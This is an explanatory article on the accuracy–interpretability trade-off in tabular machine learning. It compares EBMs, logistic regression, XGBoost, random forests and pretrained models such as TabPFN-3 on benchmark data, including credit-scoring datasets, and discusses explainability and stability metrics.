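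With tuning, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 73% of datasets, and the EBM should beat the random forest on about 62%, so the readable model ranks between the two ensembles. Without tuning, XGBoost should beat the EBM on only 54% of datasets, and the uncertainty in the ratings is as large as the gap between them. A team that leaves XGBoost at its defaults, as many do, therefore gives up readability for almost no gain in accuracy.

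Elo ratings reflect how often a method wins but not the size of its wins, so Erickson and colleagues also report how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset. On average, it was 9.4% lower than tuned XGBoost's, 15.0% lower than the tuned EBM's and 15.9% lower than the tuned random forest's.

Two details of the benchmark affect how far these results apply to a single readable model. The benchmark let EBMs train past its one-hour limit, which helped them slightly. Each tuned entry also averages eight models trained on different parts of the data, so its score is not that of a single XGBoost model or of a single EBM that a hospital could print.

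### Classification is the easier case

The averages mix classification with regression, where the model predicts a number, and the accuracy gap between XGBoost and the EBM is very different for the two. In the published scores for tuned models, XGBoost beat the EBM on 11 of 12 regression datasets, and the EBM's error was about 12% higher on average. On 29 datasets with two classes, XGBoost was ahead on 16, the EBM was ahead on 9, and they tied on 4.

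Two-class models are compared by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For loans, this is the chance that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random person who repaid. XGBoost's average lead was 0.003, or three more correctly ranked pairs per thousand, and its median lead was 0.001. The two models were within 0.005 of each other on 20 of the 29 datasets.

The table shows four credit datasets, followed by four on which XGBoost had a larger lead. TabICL is a pretrained model that needs no tuning.

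| AUC | Logistic regression | EBM | Random forest | XGBoost | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.792 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| Coupon offers to drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.842 | 0.846 |
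| Airline satisfaction | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Software defects | 0.724 | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.749 | 0.776 |
| Amazon employee access | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.854 |

On three of the four credit datasets, an EBM's AUC is at most 0.002 below XGBoost's. On German credit, XGBoost leads by 0.010, but scores there varied by about 0.02 between test folds. An EBM with default settings scored 0.790, so part of that gap comes from tuning that did not improve results on new rows.

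A readable model can lose accuracy without losing AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The lender's tree and the linear model fitted to it both have an AUC of 0.81 on the 80 borrowers if income makes no difference to the risk of punctual ones. But with a cut-off of 50%, the tree misclassifies 16 borrowers and the linear model 20, because the linear model predicts a 52.5% risk for late payers with high incomes, whose actual default rate is 30%. Moving the linear model's cut-off to 60% gives the same decisions as the tree. This recovers the loss for a lender that only accepts or refuses applicants, but not for one that sets interest rates by predicted risk.

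For datasets with more than two classes, Erickson and colleagues used log loss, which, unlike AUC, penalizes wrong probabilities. The EBM's log loss was 1% to 22% worse than XGBoost's on six of seven such datasets. The near-ties in AUC are therefore weaker evidence that the EBM's probabilities are as good as XGBoost's.

### The best accuracy at the end of 2026

Some models are now more accurate than XGBoost, which the comparison used as the accurate option. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the TabArena ranking as of June 2026, with the best version of each model. The last column is calculated from the ratings.

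| | Elo rating | Expected share of wins against XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1,673 | 85% |
| LightGBM | 1,433 | 58% |
| XGBoost | 1,375 | |
| EBM | 1,272 | 36% |
| Random forest | 1,171 | 24% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 8% |

The top four single models were all pretrained, meaning they are neural networks already trained on a huge number of other tables, often artificial ones. Such a model takes the training rows and the new rows together as input and predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without fitting a model to the new table. Only AutoGluon, a program that spends four hours training and combining many types of model, ranked above TabPFN-3, and its 22-point lead is well within the uncertainty.

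Pretrained models used to be limited to small tables. Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report in *TabPFN-3* that, on tables of up to a million rows and 200 features, their model beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours. A version that uses more computation for each prediction beats every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points.

Newer models have appeared since June. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu, updated October 2026) compares 13 models on 19 datasets. LimiX-2 came first, Kumo-Tabular second and TabPFN-3.5 third, while XGBoost came last. Logistic regression ranked above XGBoost, which contradicts TabArena, so the size of the gaps deserves little weight. Pretrained models lead in both benchmarks.

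In the June ranking, XGBoost scores 298 Elo points below TabPFN-3, and an EBM scores another 103 points below XGBoost. A lender that uses XGBoost has already accepted the larger of these two drops, perhaps because XGBoost runs well without a graphics processor or because TreeSHAP can explain it exactly. TreeSHAP works only on tree models, so it can't explain a pretrained network like TabPFN-3.

Lenders may lose little accuracy in credit scoring, whichever model they pick. TabICL, one of the leading pretrained models of 2025, was never more than 0.003 ahead of XGBoost on the four credit datasets. Later models are stronger, but they are unlikely to do much better on datasets where very different methods get nearly the same score.

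### The cost of limiting depth

XGBoost with depth-1 trees can fit only a separate curve for each feature, and depth-2 trees add only interactions between pairs of features. A depth limit therefore reduces accuracy more when the outcome depends heavily on larger combinations of features than the limit allows.

On a credit-scoring dataset, *GAM(L)A* (2022) found no statistically significant difference in AUC among an additive model without interactions, a random forest and XGBoost. Linear models did worse. The improvement over them came from replacing straight lines with curves, which trees of depth 1 can also do. The credit datasets in TabArena show a similar pattern, with the EBM achieving most of the gain over logistic regression. On Boston house prices, however, interactions mattered.

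Dimitriadis and colleagues tested larger combinations of features with an additive model made of smooth curves. The model predicted better with single-feature and pair terms than with single-feature terms alone. Adding three-feature terms required far more computation and did not seem to improve predictions significantly. This suggests that trees of depth 2 capture most of the benefit of interactions on typical tables, though the three-feature trials were preliminary and the models were not tree ensembles.

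The version with pairwise terms ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 datasets. But it includes every possible pair, which for a table with 50 features means 1,225 heat maps, too many to read. Part of its accuracy therefore comes from terms that make it unreadable in practice. An EBM keeps only the best pairs, so it may lose some accuracy.

These results are indirect, but an analyst can measure how much a depth limit reduces accuracy on a particular table. Yang and colleagues compared depths by tuning XGBoost separately at each depth from 1 to 5, trying 30 random configurations per depth with between 50 and 3,000 trees. The wide range matters because shallow trees usually need more rounds to fit the same pattern. Changing only the depth of a tuned model from 6 to 2 would exaggerate the drop in accuracy.

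### What makes the gap large or small

Noise in the outcome limits the accuracy of any model, however complicated. On the home equity data, the highest score of any method in TabArena was 0.801, compared with 0.799 for the EBM, so a more complicated model could improve on the EBM very little.

A small table has a similar effect. Suppose a tree divides 800 borrowers by six yes/no features, which makes 64 groups with an average of 12.5 people each. If the true default rate in a group is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by 14 percentage points. A pairwise term has only four groups, with an average of 200 people each, and the typical error is 3.5 points. An ensemble can therefore learn a six-way combination from 800 rows only if its effect is very large. With 80,000 rows, the error for the 64 groups falls to 1.4 points, and the ensemble can detect smaller effects.

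TabArena has two medical tables with fewer than 800 rows, one on blood donors and one on diabetes. On both, the EBM scored about 0.01 higher than XGBoost, and logistic regression also scored slightly higher.

Ensembles have an advantage when features interact strongly and the data has little noise. Whether a driver accepts a coupon plausibly depends on the combination of the offer, the time and the destination, and XGBoost led by 0.035 on that dataset. On a regression dataset on aircraft wing noise, the EBM's error was 36% higher than XGBoost's. Physical measurements often follow formulas that multiply several quantities.

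Feature engineering can also change the accuracy gap, and Erickson and colleagues did none. If risk depends on debt divided by income, an additive model needs a pairwise term to represent it, but a single curve is enough if the ratio has its own column. Someone who knows the subject can add such a column before training. In Pinchuk's simulation, adding such a ratio also helped XGBoost a great deal, so ensembles can benefit too.

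How a model handles categorical features can matter as much as the choice between a readable model and an ensemble. On the Amazon data, the EBM scored 0.841, XGBoost 0.859 and CatBoost 0.883, so CatBoost's lead over XGBoost was larger than XGBoost's lead over the EBM. CatBoost and XGBoost both use boosted trees, but CatBoost has special methods for categorical features, which probably explain much of its lead.

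These benchmarks test models on rows drawn from the same source as the training data, but a lender's future applicants may differ from its past ones. For each of 40 regression datasets, Dimitriadis and colleagues used an algorithm to search for a connected region in the middle of the data that was hard to predict. They trained models on the remaining rows and tested them on that region. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

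The likely reason is that a smooth curve continues through a gap in the data, while trees predict a constant there and jump at some arbitrary point. If so, EBMs may not share the advantage, because their curves are step functions built from trees. The test also doesn't cover changes in the relationship between features and outcome, which a recession might cause.

### Whether accurate models are harder to explain

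Kruschel and colleagues also scored the models on six measures of interpretability: additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity and visualizability. The additive models did better, but they score well on additivity by definition, so the result mostly reflects how they were designed. The scores don't measure whether a loan officer understands additive models better.

Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, distinguish three ways of judging an explanation. Researchers can ask people whether they trust or understand it, observe how quickly and accurately people complete a task with it, or calculate a score from a formula. The paper cites a study by Narayanan and colleagues that recorded people's satisfaction, response time and accuracy, and one by Schmidt and Biessmann that treated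 quick, accurate decisions as a sign of a good explanation.

Their own metrics are calculated, and one is the share of features needed to reach, say, 80% of the total importance, where a lower share means an easier explanation. This metric can favor a model whose choice of features is arbitrary. In the lender's example with reminder letters, a boosted model that assigns all the importance to late payments needs one of the two features, while a forest that divides the importance almost evenly needs both. The boosted model scores as easier to explain, although a single borrower could be the reason it uses late payments instead of reminder letters.

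Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, looked for a link between calculated explainability scores and model accuracy. They tuned a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of 32 TabArena classification datasets. They explained a few rows per class with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the output. They then grouped the results by the models' F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

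One of their measures, complexity, is the entropy of the attributions:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Here p_j is feature j's share of the total attribution. If n features have equal shares, H is ln n, so e^H can serve as the effective number of features in the explanation.

Complexity rose with the F1 score, but it was also strongly correlated with the number of features in the table (0.71), and the most accurate models happened to come from more complex tables. The rise with F1 therefore may not show that accurate models are harder to explain. Pereira and colleagues conclude that predictive performance is not the main factor in the quality of an explanation.

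The choice of explanation method made a larger difference. For models with F1 scores above 95%, on rows that all three types of model got wrong, the average complexity was 5.2 with Kernel SHAP, equivalent to about 185 equally important features, and 2.6 with feature ablation, equivalent to about 13.

Some of the apparent decline in explanation quality may also be an artifact of sampling. Kernel SHAP's faithfulness score, which measures whether changing an explanation's top-ranked features changes the prediction, fell from 0.57 for the weakest models to 0.28 for the strongest. Pereira and colleagues estimated each explanation from 200 samples, which is too few to determine attributions for the 1,776 features in one of their tables, whatever the model. TreeSHAP would avoid this problem for the two ensembles because it doesn't sample.

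A more basic limit is that the study groups models from different datasets by F1 score and does not compare the three models on the same table, so it can't show whether XGBoost is harder to explain than logistic regression when both score loan applicants. It does show that accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how long or faithful an explanation will be.

### Whether accurate models have less stable explanations

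Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested whether accuracy and stability are associated. They used 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, with a range of importance measures and models, including linear models, single trees, random forests, XGBoost and neural networks. They measured stability by retraining the models on 100 random train/test splits of each dataset and comparing the feature rankings.

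One of their measures, average overlap, compares the top k features of two rankings A and B:

$$AO = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k} \frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

A_d and B_d are the first d features of each ranking. Suppose one model ranks late payments, income and debt in that order, and the next ranks income, late payments and debt. The share of features in common is 0 for the top one, 1 for the top two and 1 for the top three, so the average overlap is 0.67. Comparing only which features appear in the top three would give perfect agreement.

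The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. Gan and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against its stability within each dataset. Most of the fitted lines were flat, and only two datasets had a significant slope. In one of these, a genetic dataset, the neural networks were both inaccurate and unstable, so stability rose with accuracy, contrary to the supposed trade-off. For a given method, datasets with higher accuracy did not have significantly more stable rankings.

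Models with nearly the same accuracy could differ greatly in stability. On a DNA sequencing dataset, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method was below 0.3. Readable models were not generally more stable. Gan and colleagues found that permutation importance with a forest sometimes gave more stable rankings than simpler models did, and that no method was the most stable in every case.

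Finding no significant link does not prove that no link exists. Each line was fitted to only a few methods, and the results varied so much between datasets that the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. Still, the data do not support the idea that a lender must accept less stable explanations to get better predictions, or that a less accurate model would give more stable explanations.

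Pereira and colleagues measured the other kind of stability, which is how much explanations change when the input shifts slightly and the model stays the same. Explanations tended to change more for models with higher F1 scores. Average sensitivity, where higher values mean larger changes, rose from 1.05 in the lowest-F1 group to 1.40 in the highest for Kernel SHAP, and from 0.13 to 0.37 for LIME. Feature ablation showed no clear trend. As with complexity, the more accurate models were trained on different tables from the less accurate ones, so the rise may come from the data.

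### When a small gain is worth having

When models are nearly perfect, a small difference in AUC can be a large relative difference in error. On the airline data, XGBoost scored 0.994 and the EBM 0.986. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, XGBoost ranked 6 in the wrong order and the EBM ranked 14, more than twice as many. In fraud detection or equipment monitoring, where staff check every alarm, fewer ranking errors could save a lot of work.

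The value of extra accuracy also depends on the number of loans. Suppose an ensemble prevents one more default per 1,000 loans than an EBM, and each default costs $5,000. A lender with 2,000 loans a year saves $10,000, which may not cover the cost of producing and checking explanations. A lender with a million loans saves $5 million. The savings go to the lender, but much of the harm from an opaque model falls on refused applicants who get misleading reasons.

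A company that chooses XGBoost because an extra 0.003 in AUC is worth millions should also be testing pretrained models and combinations of many models, and would need a reason other than accuracy to keep XGBoost. For a lender with tables like the four credit datasets, the first thing to try is an EBM trained on the same rows as the ensemble, with both models tuned equally carefully and scored on their predicted probabilities as well as on AUC.
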